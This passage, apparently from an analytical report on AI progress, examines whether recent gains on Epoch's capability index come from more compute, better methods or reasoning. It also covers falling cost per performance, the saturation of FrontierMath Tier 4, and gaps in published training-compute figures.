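If each doubling of effective compute always adds 2.8 points and training compute always grows fivefold a year, efficiency must have grown about 1.5-fold a year to produce the gains of 8 points a year before April 2024, and 8.5-fold a year to produce the 15 points a year afterwards. Alternatively, if efficiency grew threefold a year throughout, each doubling must have come to add almost twice as many points as before. The index fits both explanations equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, some of which comes from comparing closely related models.

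Faster growth in compute probably does not explain why progress sped up, because growth in the supply of compute slowed over the same period. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures cover capacity for all uses, however, and developers could have shifted more of it to training.

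Reasoning accounts for part of the rise. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 less than a month after V3, and made it by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base version. In Epoch's table, R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, and their scores differ by 5.7 points. Epoch's two trend lines are about 5 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. At 2.8 points per doubling of training compute, a gain of 5 to 7 points without reasoning would take roughly 3.5 to 6 times the compute.

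Such a gain happens once, when a developer adds reasoning. The faster pace since then must come from something that keeps growing, such as the compute spent on reinforcement learning or on each answer. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which work longer on each question, roughly show how much extra compute per answer helps. They beat the standard versions by 0.5 points for o3, 0.3 for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The benefit seems to be growing, but it is small compared with 14 points a year. Reinforcement learning and other training methods may therefore explain more of the gain. If so, Ord's argument that reinforcement learning gets expensive once it is no longer a small part of the budget would apply to much of the recent progress.

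Reasoning can't explain all of the acceleration, because models without it also improved faster. The best score among these models rose by 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in less than eleven months, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, which could exaggerate the contrast. But the timing fits the April 2024 break, which came five months before the first reasoning model.

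There is little direct evidence that, with the same methods, each doubling of compute now improves performance more than it used to. If anything, the Llama 3.1 scores suggest that each doubling adds less.

### What performance costs

Prices measure returns in a unit that buyers care about. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on difficult science questions and competition mathematics between April 2024 and November 2025. It counts the cost of running the whole test, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token but cost more overall if it generates far more tokens. Among the models that offer the most performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall is smaller by almost a factor of two when other models are included, possibly because developers also care about speed and other abilities. Stewart (2026),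 in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an Epoch AI report that found that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than they did for any earlier transformative technology.

These savings come from matching earlier results, and the newest results are still expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a score of 65. Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and wrote 275 million tokens (pieces of text), almost four times the median for competing models.

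If prices keep falling at the recent rate, the same performance will cost about $3 to $5 per task a year later, but neither price shows how much one more point costs. Measuring that would require comparing the costs of models of different strength on the same tasks on the same day, then repeating the comparison a year later.

Training costs allow a cruder estimate. The cost of the largest runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings. At 15 points a year, each doubling has therefore coincided with a gain of about 8 points, compared with about 4.4 before April 2024 if costs grew at the same rate then. By this measure, the return per doubling of spending has improved considerably, though the return per added dollar has still been falling.

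### One benchmark from launch to saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows why single tests mislead. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to the news site QbitAI. A few months later, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected they were overestimating the difficulty because nearly every model still scored close to zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

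The table shows what scores would have been between those two dates if capability had risen at a steady pace. The three middle scores come from the index's logistic formula, not from tests.

| Months after launch | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | |
| 3.5 | 22% | +17 |
| 7 | 59% | +38 |
| 10.5 | 89% | +29 |
| 14 | 97.6% | +9 |

The apparent acceleration over the first seven months and the apparent slowdown over the last seven both reflect how the test's scores relate to capability. Once a model scores 97.6%, even one ten times as capable could score at most 2.4 percentage points higher.

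The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable. Errors in an answer key especially lower the scores of strong models, which can make progress appear to level off.

The index handles saturation better because it gives more weight to benchmarks that still separate the models, but it needs a steady supply of harder ones. The 90% interval was 3.2 points wide for o3 (April 2025) and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). One reason may be that few benchmarks are still hard enough for the newest models. Another is that Epoch fixes the scale at GPT-5, so scores become less certain further from it.

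### The missing compute figures

The biggest gap in the data is training compute. Developers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't publish it, and there seem to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so their return per FLOP can't be calculated. The figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute comes from a trend fitted to earlier models.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and training GPT-5 probably took about 10^26, a fifth as much as Grok 4. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose 24 points while training compute rose about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. That is roughly 10 points per doubling, nearly four times the gain when methods are held fixed. Better methods and longer reasoning presumably account for the difference.

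Fable 5.2 is another 24 points above GPT-5. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the field took 15 months to get from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. Whether the return on compute rose or fell depends on how much compute Anthropic used to train Fable 5.2, which it has not published.

| Fable 5.2's training compute, relative to GPT-5 | Points per doubling of training compute |
|---|---|
| 2x | 24 |
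| 5x | 10 |
| 25x | 5.2 |
| 100x | 3.6 |

If Fable 5.2 used five times as much compute as GPT-5, the return on compute stayed the same and progress came faster. If it used 100 times as much, the return fell by nearly two thirds, and most of the speedup came from using more compute.

Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published a new kind of evidence, a record of how the perplexity of its models, measured after initial training, has improved over time. OpenAI proposed this as a way to track the pace of progress and asked other developers to publish the same data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. This is the prediction error that scaling laws describe, in a different form, so it has no ceiling of 100% and doesn't depend on which benchmarks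 are popular. Tracking returns would also require each model's training compute. Perplexity also leaves out everything that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add.

Telling better methods apart from a steeper curve would require knowing how much compute each leading model used for initial training, for reinforcement learning and for answering the test questions. It would also require results from a few smaller models trained with the same recipe. If methods have improved but the curve is unchanged, models of every size should score higher than before, and the score gaps between sizes should be the same. A steeper curve should also have widened those gaps. AI companies probably already have most of these numbers, because they routinely train small versions before a large run.
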